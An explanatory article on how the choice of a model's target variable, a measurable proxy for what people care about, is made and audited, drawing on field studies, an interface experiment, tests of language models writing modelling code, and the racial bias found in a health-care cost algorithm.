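# How the choice of a model's target variable is recorded and audited before training

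## What a target variable is and why ordinary testing cannot check it

The target variable of a predictive model is the quantity that its developers train it to predict. A bank might build a model that predicts which borrowers will miss payments, and a hospital one that predicts which patients will need readmission. The people who commission these models usually care about something broader, such as who is creditworthy or how good the hospital's care is. Databases don't record these directly, so developers pick a stand-in that they can measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for cases where the stand-in captures the real concern imperfectly.

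Someone makes this choice early in a project, and all the model's later predictions depend on it. Auditing the choice means asking, ideally before training, whether the stand-in is close enough to what people care about. A written record of the reasons makes that question easier to ask. Developers' routine tests of a finished model do not answer it, and a little notation helps explain why.

### From a "good" employee to a column of data

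Most of the models discussed here are built by supervised learning. Developers gather past cases, each with features (facts available at the time of the decision) and a label (the value of the target variable for that case). An algorithm then searches for a function that closely predicts the labels from the features, and this function is the model. In ordinary testing, developers run the model on cases they kept out of the training data and count how often its output agrees with the label.

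To find "good" employees with an algorithm, an employer has to choose a measurable property that stands for "good", and the labels come from that choice. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that there are usually many ways to define "good", that reasonable people will disagree about them, and that each definition can disadvantage protected groups more or less. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants personable sales staff. Being personable is hard to define and measure, so the employer may settle on sales figures, which are easier to monitor. The task then changes from finding good employees to predicting applicants' sales.

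In that example "good employee" is the construct, the thing people actually care about and cannot observe directly. Sales figures are the proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Once the developers train a model on sales figures, the proxy is also the target variable, and the £310,000 that one particular employee sold in her first year would be a label. (Writers on discrimination also use "proxy" for an input, such as a postcode, that stands in for race or sex. That is a different problem.)

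Instead of sales figures, the same employer could predict how well an applicant will work with colleagues or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them, as Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. Even a target that looks like a plain fact involves a similar decision. Lenders predict default, for example, but someone has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

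### What a test set can and cannot measure

Y* stands for the outcome people care about, which nobody observes, and Y for the proxy that the model predicts in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this notation for pairs such as job performance and supervisors' reviews, creditworthiness and loan default, or medical need and the cost of care. U stands for all the outcomes an organisation does observe, which for an employee might include sales, reviews, absences and months before leaving. The team chooses a rule g that turns U into a single quantity, the proxy Y = g(U). The rule may be as simple as "take first-year sales", or it may combine several outcomes with weights. X stands for the features, such as the contents of a job application, and the model is a function f whose output f(X) predicts Y.

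Anyone who relies on the model is relying on two claims. One is that f(X) is close to Y. Developers can check this, because they have both X and Y for every case they held back. The other is that Y is close to Y*, and here there is nothing to put beside Y for comparison. For yes-or-no outcomes the relation between the two is simple:

P(f(X) ≠ Y*) ≤ P(f(X) ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Y*)

The left side is the model's real error rate. A test set estimates the first term on the right. The choice of g fixes the second term before any training, so no improvement to f can shrink it. If f reproduces Y perfectly, the first term is zero and the real error rate equals the second term. Coston (2026) warns in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that standard evaluations risk validating algorithms that are accurate for the proxy but invalid for the intended target.

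Suppose a service wants to find people in need in two groups of 100 people each. In each group, 30 people are in need. The label marks 27 of the 30 in group A, 15 of the 30 in group B, and nobody else. A model then learns to reproduce the label perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| In need (Y* = 1) | 30 | 30 |
| Positive label (Y = 1) | 27 | 15 |
| Model's accuracy on test data | 100% | 100% |
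| People in need whom the model misses | 3 (10%) | 15 (50%) |

Measured against need itself, the model makes 18 errors in 200 cases, so its real accuracy is 91%. Even that figure makes the model look better than it is, because all 18 errors involve people who should have had help, and 15 of those people are in one group. Splitting the test results by group, a common fairness check, still shows 100% accuracy for both groups.

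In the data, 27% of group A and only 15% of group B have a positive label, which hints at the problem. But the features and labels would be the same if only 15 people in group B were really in need, and in that case the model would miss nobody in group B. No statistic computed from X and Y can distinguish the two cases, because X and Y are identical in both. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the dataset about how the labels were produced.

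Test scores can also favour the worse model. A second model that correctly identifies all 60 people in need scores 91% on the same test data, with 18 apparent false alarms, 15 of them in group B. A team that chooses between the two models by test accuracy will reject the second one.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not help either. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why with the example of a person's height. If a ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings converges on the true height. On dating profiles, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles gives a precise estimate that is too high. A label that misses half the need in one group has the same kind of systematic error.

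The gap between testing f and testing g appears in published research too. Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* examines a 2015 article in which Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used mobile phone records to predict poverty in Rwanda. For their labels, the researchers surveyed about 900 subscribers by phone about what they owned and condensed the answers into an index. By district, the model's predictions correlated at 0.916 with a wealth index from an established household survey. This is good evidence that phone records can reproduce a survey index, but it does not show whether an index of possessions captures the kind of poverty that an aid programme exists to relieve. Mussgnug finds no substantial discussion of that question in the article or its supplement.

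When developers describe a model's output as "poverty" and not as a particular index, many critics blame naivety about measurement. Mussgnug thinks naivety is only part of the explanation, because the description also makes the predictions look relevant to policy without anyone having to argue that they are. If that is right, teaching developers the difference between a construct and a proxy will not be enough to make them record it.

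### Three routes from the choice of target to unequal outcomes

The two-group example shows one way a choice of target can disadvantage a group. Passi and Barocas describe three, drawing on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014).

The target itself may be more common in some groups than in others. For example, an employer might choose to predict which applicants will stay in the job. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that Evolv, which built a tool for this purpose, found that the distance between a worker's home and workplace was one of the best predictors of turnover. Where housing is racially segregated, that distance can track race closely, and Evolv left it out. If commuting really does drive people to quit, some groups will be less likely to stay even if the records are accurate. Passi and Barocas note that choosing such a target is not in itself illegal discrimination,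 since the employer may have a defensible reason to want it. The case is harder when a different target would have served the business just as well with a smaller gap between groups.

Alternatively, the records may be less accurate for some groups. If managers have marked down disabled employees who performed as well as their colleagues, a model trained on those reviews will learn to do the same. Using arrests to measure crime raises a similar problem. The two-group example involves this kind of error, which Passi and Barocas regard as particularly pernicious because the test labels normally come from the same process as the training labels. When both sets are wrong in the same way, they write, "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes."

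Finally, the available features may predict the target less accurately for some groups. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's university. Barocas and Selbst observe that members of some protected groups graduate from the favoured universities at lower rates, so a model that relies on this feature will overlook more of the capable applicants from those groups. Even with perfectly accurate labels, such a model would make more errors about one group than another.

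If a target is harder to predict for one group, ordinary testing will show a difference in error rates on the held-back cases, as long as somebody looks at the groups separately. Uneven distribution and uneven measurement both show up as a difference in how often each group has a positive label, and nobody can tell from the data alone which is responsible. The distinction matters because uneven distribution calls for an argument about whether the employer should want that quality at all, while uneven measurement calls for a better measure.

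Watson-Daniels and colleagues add selection bias to the list. An organisation may observe an outcome more often in some groups than in others, even where the true rates are the same. For example, an employer has sales figures only for the people it hired. If it rarely hired from some group, it has few labels for that group, and even the test of f gives little evidence of how the model will treat those applicants.

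### Construct validity

Psychologists call the property that g may lack construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to. The idea dates from the 1950s, and machine learning researchers have taken it up fairly recently. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement as Bricolage* that discussions of construct validity in predictive modelling mostly concern whether the target variable reflects the construct developers have in mind.

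Construct validity comes in degrees, and no single score can establish it. Researchers combine several kinds of evidence, such as whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. So although nobody can test g the way developers test f, people can still use evidence and argument to assess the choice of g.

American employment rules already call for some of this. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as Barocas and Selbst describe them, an employer who screens applicants for a trait such as honesty should have empirical evidence that the procedure relates to the trait and that the trait relates to important behaviour at work. A high test score for f can support only the first of these claims, and only if the labels are a fair measure of honesty.

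Construct validity also presupposes a goal. If the employer in the sales example wants only revenue, sales figures are close to being the goal itself. A critic who thinks the firm should value kindness to customers then disagrees with the firm's aims, and no measurement study will resolve that disagreement.

### What has to be settled before training

Four decisions determine a model's labels: the goal, the target that stands in for it, the source of the data, and the time horizon. A team can record all four before training. The source matters because two teams can both say they predict "job performance" while one takes its labels from sales records and the other from supervisors' opinions, and the two sets of labels will have quite different errors.

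The time horizon is easy to overlook. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in the US justice system for their risk of reoffending, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", and Jacobs and Wallach call this the most important assumption in its documentation. A three-month or ten-year window would give the same people different labels. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a failure caused only by the window, in the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period. Even with every payment recorded correctly, someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so lose money they were entitled to.

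These decisions are part of problem formulation, the work of turning a goal into a prediction task. Guerdan and colleagues also include later choices in problem formulation, including how an organisation converts predictions into decisions. A team can revise some of these later choices after training without changing the labels, but changing the target requires training the model again.

Some researchers have proposed that data scientists should finalise the whole formulation before they train a model, much as social scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment. Guerdan and colleagues object that developers discover what their data can support by working with it, often by training a trial model and then changing the target. They would rather have teams set minimum standards in advance, for validity as well as accuracy, and stay free to revise the target within them. On that view,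 an audit should happen before a team trains the model it means to use, though the team may already have tried and dropped several targets by then.

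## How teams settle on a target

Textbook guidance puts the choice of target at the start of a project. In CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted step-by-step guide to data mining, the first phase is "business understanding", in which teams establish what the organisation wants and convert it into a prediction problem. The guide gives little detail on the conversion. Its diagram is a circle because teams are expected to go back to earlier phases. Field research suggests that they do so often, and that the target they end up with can be quite different from the one they started with.

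### From "lead quality" to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas studied a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of field notes. They describe a project involving a subsidiary, "CarCorp", which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history, and sells those details to car dealers. The trade calls each of these people a lead. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

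Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and from there arrived at "financeability", meaning whether the person could get a loan. But dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer might finance a person whom another would turn away. The staff therefore set out to match each lead with the dealer most likely to approve the loan, and made the dealer's decision the target.

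The data scientists then searched for records of those decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to report which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists advised the business team to start collecting this information. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they had.

They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. The Fair Credit Reporting Act prohibits CarCorp from obtaining a person's exact score without explicit consent, and applicants have no reason to give it to a company that doesn't lend. But CarCorp had approximate scores for about 10% of its leads, from affiliates and lending agencies, and adding them had improved its predictions of who would get a loan. So the business team asked whether machine learning could predict the scores of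 the other 90%.

Suppliers gave the approximate scores in different ranges. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500 and 501–550. A data scientist, whom Passi and Barocas call Alex, had started to reconcile the ranges when the business analysts suggested a simpler approach. Market analysis and some word of mouth indicated that a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so Alex could sort everyone into two classes. The target became whether a person's score was above or below 500.

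The range 476–525 included scores on both sides of the cutoff, and many leads were in it. On those leads, Alex's models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex could not tell whether it would be useful without buying it first, and they decided against it. The project stopped two months later because nobody could build an accurate model of the target or think of another target that the data would support.

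Low accuracy ended the project. Nobody had concluded that a score above 500 was a poor measure of lead quality, and with better data the same target might well have gone into use. The business analyst later attributed the failure to the thousands of reasons people have bad credit, which make one low score hard to tell from another. As Passi and Barocas point out, this explains why the team could not predict the last target but does not address the original goal of sending dealers better leads.

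Under the matching approach, most people had some chance of reaching a dealer, including people with very low scores whom dealers had sometimes financed before, while under the 500 rule anyone scoring below 500 might never reach one. Passi and Barocas do not regard matching as plainly fairer, since a model that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their prejudices, and the 500 rule might have sent dealers kinds of borrowers they were unfamiliar with. The researchers did not see staff explicitly debate the ethics of either version.

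This is one project in one company. Passi and Barocas chose it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, although they report similar dynamics in other projects. Alex was already working with the 500 line on 13 June 2017, in the month the fieldwork began. The quoted interviews with the project manager and business analyst took place in November, after the project had stopped, so the account of the early steps probably rests largely on recollection.

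### What data scientists trade against validity

In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Each described a past project and then worked through an invented one, such as choosing an outcome to stand for the "medical acuity" of emergency patients. The researchers found that participants judged possible targets on five criteria.

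| Criterion | What the data scientist asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target reflect the construct? | One participant doubted that a 12-hour stay in an emergency department shows how sick someone is, because crowding and staffing also lengthen stays |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it well enough? | A diabetes researcher gave up on a cardiovascular outcome that was hard to predict |
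| Simplicity | Can other people understand and maintain it? | The director of an essay-scoring team dropped a model with several targets because it made for "flakier code" |
| Portability | Will the definition work in other places? | A developer of veterinary models used coarse health information so that they would run in different clinics |
| Resources | What does it cost to get the labels? | A developer of tutoring software would not ask for more tests, because tests take up school time |

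When a target fell short on one of these, participants changed it, and Guerdan and colleagues group the changes into five strategies. The quickest is piggybacking, which means borrowing from an earlier project. One participant suggested predicting whether applicants would earn a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done the same. Borrowing can cause problems when the new setting differs from the old one. The essay-scoring team adopted the most prominent accuracy metric in its field, and the resulting model almost never awarded the top mark of six. Some students attempted an essay as many as 60 times trying to get one. The team then switched to a metric that gave students some chance of succeeding.

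Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students defined it as a gap:

work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

A student with a grade average of 2.9, whose test scores predict 3.4, would get −0.5 and look like someone who doesn't try. The participant later taught a first-year class and noticed that students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework. The predictions were also associated with who stayed in college and graduated. This is some evidence of validity, but not much, because illness or a part-time job would also pull grades below what test scores predict, and either could make a student more likely to drop out.

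The diabetes researcher's change is an example of swapping, which replaces one outcome with another. The researcher wanted to predict "health complications" and switched to a measure of kidney function after the cardiovascular outcome proved too hard to predict. Kidney function was easier partly because the model's inputs included kidney biomarkers closely related to how the outcome was defined. The researcher accepted this overlap because the project was a demonstration of a method, but would have worried more about it in a model for clinical use. Guerdan and colleagues also count CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to credit scores as a swap.

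Bridging is useful when a good measure exists but is scarce. The developer of tutoring software wanted to know whether new content helped weak readers, but had proper test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a model to estimate reading ability from how students behaved in an early lesson, checked the estimates against the available scores, and then used the model for the other schools. Of the five strategies, this one has the clearest built-in check on the substitute measure, although the check covers only the schools that supplied scores.

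The last strategy, refining, keeps the outcome but adjusts its definition. The veterinary developer needed a rule for deciding from a pet's records whether it had a given disease. A vet and the developer read clinical notes, found animals that the rule had misclassified, and amended the rule, for example by adding a condition on white blood cell count. They stopped after 20 to 30 rounds, when they thought the rule covered the main features of the disease, and accepted that about 10% of cases would still have the wrong label.

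Participants held some of the five criteria more firmly than others. Several had a fixed cut-off for predictive performance, and one would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AU-ROC of 0.7. (AU-ROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.) Participants were more flexible about validity. The tutoring developer was content with "at least some confidence" because the stakes were low. Guerdan and colleagues think the difference arises because performance is a single number, while validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence. They saw signs in several projects of what they call standard erosion, where a team relaxes its validity standard a little with each new version of the target.

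A firm cut-off for accuracy combined with a loose standard for validity can make a model worse while its test results improve. Take two invented yes-or-no targets. The first matches the construct in 90% of cases, and a model predicts it with 75% accuracy. The second matches the construct in only 70% of cases, but a model predicts it with 88% accuracy. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's output differs from the construct whenever exactly one of them occurs:

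First target: 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 30% wrong

Second target: 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.30 ≈ 35% wrong

A team that requires 80% test accuracy would reject the first target and accept the second. This mistake is easy to make because, in practice, the team would not know the 90% and 70% figures.

One of the 15 participants did stop a project over validity, although it had strong support and was nearly complete. The model was meant to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for people who already seemed ill, so the labels gave little information about the ordinary patients on whom the clinic would use the model. Guerdan and colleagues attribute the discovery to the participant's personal interest in biostatistics; the team's performance figures would not have revealed the problem. After abandoning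 the project, the participant learned of the case-control method, an established statistical approach that suited the data.

The interviews show how the participants reason, but they are weak evidence of how good the targets were. Participants came from the researchers' professional networks and described their own work. The developer of the tutoring project, for example, called it "a really big success". All of them had some grounding in their field, and many of the examples come from highly experienced people, so less experienced teams may well do worse.

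### An experiment with 55 candidate targets

In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how performance figures and recommendations affect the choice of target variable. They recruited 48 university students who had taken at least a course or tutorial in machine learning, 33 of whom had applied it to a real problem. The students played data scientists working in a university's student affairs office during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students with mental health problems and offer them therapy, and the other was to find students whose academic performance was dropping and offer them tutoring.

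For each task, participants could build a target from ten yes-or-no survey outcomes, using either one outcome or two joined by "or". This gave 55 candidates, 10 single and 45 paired. In the mental health task, the outcomes ranged from frequent worry about one's mental health to frequent online grocery shopping. Software could quickly train a model on any candidate and report the model's sensitivity, which is the share of students with a positive label that the model correctly labels as positive.

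Every participant could look up sensitivity, but the four interfaces gave different help:

- The baseline interface made no recommendations.
- Performance First ranked the candidates by sensitivity.
- Relevance First ranked them by estimated relevance to the goal and displayed the estimate.
- Pareto Front displayed both figures. At the top it put the candidates that no alternative could improve on in one respect without being worse in the other.

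Each participant did both tasks, using a different interface for each, so 24 people used each interface. A text model estimated relevance by scoring how similar the wording of a target was to that of the goal.

The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. A plus sign means the interface named first did better.

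| Comparison | Relevance scored by the text model | Relevance based on participants' judgments | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance First against baseline | +1.14 | No significant difference reported | Lower (no g reported) |
| Pareto Front against baseline | +1.16 | +0.75 (p = 0.066) | −0.84 |
| Relevance First against Performance First | +1.33 | +0.78 | −0.84 |
| Pareto Front against Performance First | +1.34 | +0.84 | −1.13 |

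People who saw a relevance score chose more relevant targets and accepted models with lower sensitivity. Guo and colleagues call the opposite tendency "performance bias", a preference for targets that models predict well even when those targets fit the goal less closely. It appeared even among Baseline users, who saw no recommendations. They started with relevant candidates and gradually drifted toward ones with higher sensitivity. Relevance First users drifted in the same direction but stopped sooner, apparently because they saw the relevance score falling. Users who began with a list ranked by performance looked for more relevant options, but mostly among the candidates with high sensitivity.

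Participants did not seem to notice the effect on their choices. Whichever interface they used, they rated their final target "moderately relevant" on average and said they had given the two considerations similar weight. One Performance First user described changing targets after seeing the higher sensitivities, then thinking harder about the new ones until they found "a reason that this could be relevant". A justification written this way would look sensible to a reviewer, who could not tell that the participant had seen the score before finding the reason.

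The main result involves a circularity, because the text model that measured relevance also supplied the score on two of the interfaces. People who followed the score would automatically do well on that measure. To address this, Guo and colleagues asked participants before each task to judge which target in each of 30 pairs was more relevant, and built a second relevance measure from the answers. The effects are smaller on this measure, as the table shows, and the comparisons with the baseline are no longer statistically significant. Together, the two measures give decent evidence that ranking by performance leads to less relevant choices than ranking by relevance, and weaker evidence that people drift away from relevant targets when left to themselves.

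The researchers also designed the tasks so that relevance and performance conflicted. For the academic task, they reused the mental health data under new names and gave the most relevant name to the outcome that was hardest to predict. The experiment therefore can't show how often the two conflict in real data. The researchers suggest that fast feedback encourages the drift, but they had no slower interface for comparison, since all four gave fast feedback. Experts might also resist the drift better than students. An earlier version of the study, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), had 20 participants and tested only the relevance-first and performance-first approaches. It found the same bias among people who used the performance-first approach.

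### When a language model writes the code

Analysts now often ask a language model to write the modelling code, and the language model may decide part of the target without anyone discussing it. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic for one mistake in choosing the target, which can arise when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes.

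Suppose an employment service wants to offer a job course to the people who would earn least without it. Its records include people who took the course, and their later earnings partly reflect its benefits. A model trained on everyone's earnings will therefore underestimate how much the people helped by the course need it. One remedy is to train the model only on people who did not take the course, provided the recorded features account for who took it.

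With no hint in the request, the six older models never handled this correctly in the child welfare or health care tasks, and did so 20% of the time in the employment task. Five newer models, available in September 2026, did so 23% of the time in child welfare, 2% in health care and 78% in employment. Zhang and Coston suspect that the employment figure is higher because the dataset is famous in research on this problem. When they added a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newer models' success rate rose to at least 99% in all three tasks, and the older models' rose to between 51% and 57%.

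In 57% of the newer models' responses to the child welfare task without hints, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not fix it. Most of those responses included an explicit warning. Someone who ran the code without reading the text would miss the warning.

Zhang and Coston fixed the outcome in advance, so their results don't show whether a language model would pick a good proxy from a list. They cite an Anthropic study relevant to how much a model's suggestion would influence the choice. In that study, 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

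### Planning or adaptation

Researchers who want teams to finalise the target before training think better planning should prevent later changes to it. In the measurement tradition of the social sciences, a researcher defines the construct, designs a way to measure it and only then collects data. A team that changes its measure after seeing results loses the safeguard this order provides. The direction of the changes supports this view, since CarCorp's staff, the diabetes researcher and the students using the baseline interface all moved toward targets they hoped would be easier to predict. If they were simply correcting mistakes, some of them would probably have moved toward targets that were harder to predict.

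Guerdan and colleagues defend the improvised approach as a reasonable response to scarce data. The participant with the coeliac project said, "ultimately, you can't create data that don't exist." Better planning would not have given CarCorp the dealers' decisions. The most relevant target may also produce a useless model. Guo and colleagues describe research by Lauritsen and others that compared four ways of defining sepsis prediction for hospital patients. Depending on the definition, there was one positive case for every 15 negative ones or one for every 750, and model performance varied greatly. An alarm that is nearly always false won't help clinicians, even if its target closely matches what they want to know. Some late changes are also clearly improvements, such as the vet's 20 to 30 rounds of corrections.

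Both sides are partly right, because whether a change is justified depends largely on what prompted it. The vet changed a definition after finding animals with the wrong label, which is evidence about the definition's validity. The diabetes researcher changed an outcome after seeing a poor performance score, which doesn't show whether kidney function represents "health complications" better or worse. A rule that freezes the target before any modelling would block both changes.

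The minimum standards that Guerdan and colleagues propose would allow the vet's corrections and might slow the other kind of change, but a minimum for validity is hard to state. The students' experience suggests that even a rough relevance score can slow such changes, but similarity of wording is a poor substitute for validity. "Supervisor's rating of job performance" would probably score well against "job performance" however prejudiced the supervisor was. None of these researchers compared teams that planned with teams that improvised, so it is still unknown which approach produces better targets.

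The target often changes after modelling has begun, so the timing of an audit matters. A reviewer who approved CarCorp's plan at the outset would have approved dealers' decisions as the target, and might never have heard about the 500 line, which came from a conversation about how to tidy up overlapping ranges. To catch such a change, a team needs to keep dated versions of the target record, with the reason for each change and whether anyone had already seen performance figures. It also needs to repeat any validity tests on the new target.

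## Health care cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex health problems. Patients who enrol get attention from dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

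Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). A large academic hospital gave them the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, and they also knew the tool's target variable. Outsiders rarely get this much access. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

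Whether a patient would benefit from the programme is a question about cause and effect. Health systems simplify it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, but needs are not in the data either. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that no variable called "future health needs" exists, so developers used future health care costs as a proxy.

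The tool predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw more information about them and considered whether the programme would help.

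### Equal scores, unequal health

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another. Let R be the score, C the patient's cost and H the number of active chronic illnesses, with E[ ] meaning an average:

Calibrated for cost: E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

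Calibrated for health: E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the tool came close to the first equality and was far from the second.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

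At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. These measurements of severity help check the count of illnesses, which includes only diagnosed ones. People who have trouble getting care may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could understate the gap.

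The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. (The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held constant the specific illnesses and not just their number.) To see how this affects the score, suppose that each chronic illness adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly cost, an invented figure:

yearly cost = base + 3,000 × illnesses − 1,801 (if the patient is Black)

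With four illnesses, a White patient costs $12,000 above the base and a Black patient costs $10,199 above it. Black patients reach $12,000 at an average of 4.6 illnesses. A perfect predictor of cost would therefore give the same score to White patients with four illnesses and Black patients with an average of 4.6, although the Black patients are sicker.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not help, probably because a patient's past spending already reflects how easily that patient gets care. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and these barriers are more common among poorer people. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more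 of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had less spending on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is not a forecast of what a better target would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year concerned, data that no model would have in advance.

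### The same patients with three different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues made a more realistic estimate by training three new models in the same way on different labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

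For each model, the researchers selected the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk. The middle three columns below give the share of all costs or illnesses in the test data that this group accounted for.

| Label used in training | Total cost | Avoidable cost | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
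| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model performed best on the label it was trained on and reasonably well on the other two. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the performance as notably similar, which is fair for avoidable cost but slightly overstates the similarity for the other labels. The model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of those conditions than the model trained on total cost. The Black share of the top-risk group varied much more, nearly doubling from one label to another.

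The researchers call this label choice bias, meaning systematic error, often against one group, caused by training on a proxy that differs from what people care about. A team that compared the three models only on predictive performance would have seen little sign of it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that bias from mismeasured proxies is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

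### How much doctors corrected

The score did not decide enrolment by itself. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the tool, called it "just one of many data elements" and said the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. If doctors had recognised the sicker patients among those with similar scores, they could have offset much of the bias.

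Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing actual enrolment with simulated alternatives. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each score band, at the band's actual enrolment rate, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been picked. The actual share was therefore about a tenth of the way from the first simulated figure to the second, and the researchers report that its difference from the random-selection figure was not statistically significant.

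These figures do not isolate the doctors' judgement, because enrolment also depended on factors such as which clinic a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. They still give good reason to doubt that human review at this hospital was an effective safeguard against a poor target. Doctors received referrals only after the score had ranked the patients, and a patient below the 55th percentile would not normally have been referred to them this way.

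### The case for predicting cost

Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Sicker people also generally cost more to treat, and no single measure captures something as broad as health. Obermeyer told Scientific American, for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone ..." and is available in many datasets without any cleaning.

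Predicting cost was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies developed similar models. A developer who followed the industry standard would have had no obvious reason to choose a different target.

Even a health system interested only in saving money had a reason to predict avoidable cost instead of total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore a closer match to the savings the programme can make. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5% of it, against 18.7% for the model trained on total cost.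 Switching to avoidable cost would also have raised the Black share of the top-risk group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

UnitedHealth also defended the tool on narrower grounds, saying in a statement quoted by Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* that the researchers had confirmed the model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." That is true, but the criticism concerned the model's target, not the accuracy of its predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the tool's stated goal as predicting complex health needs.

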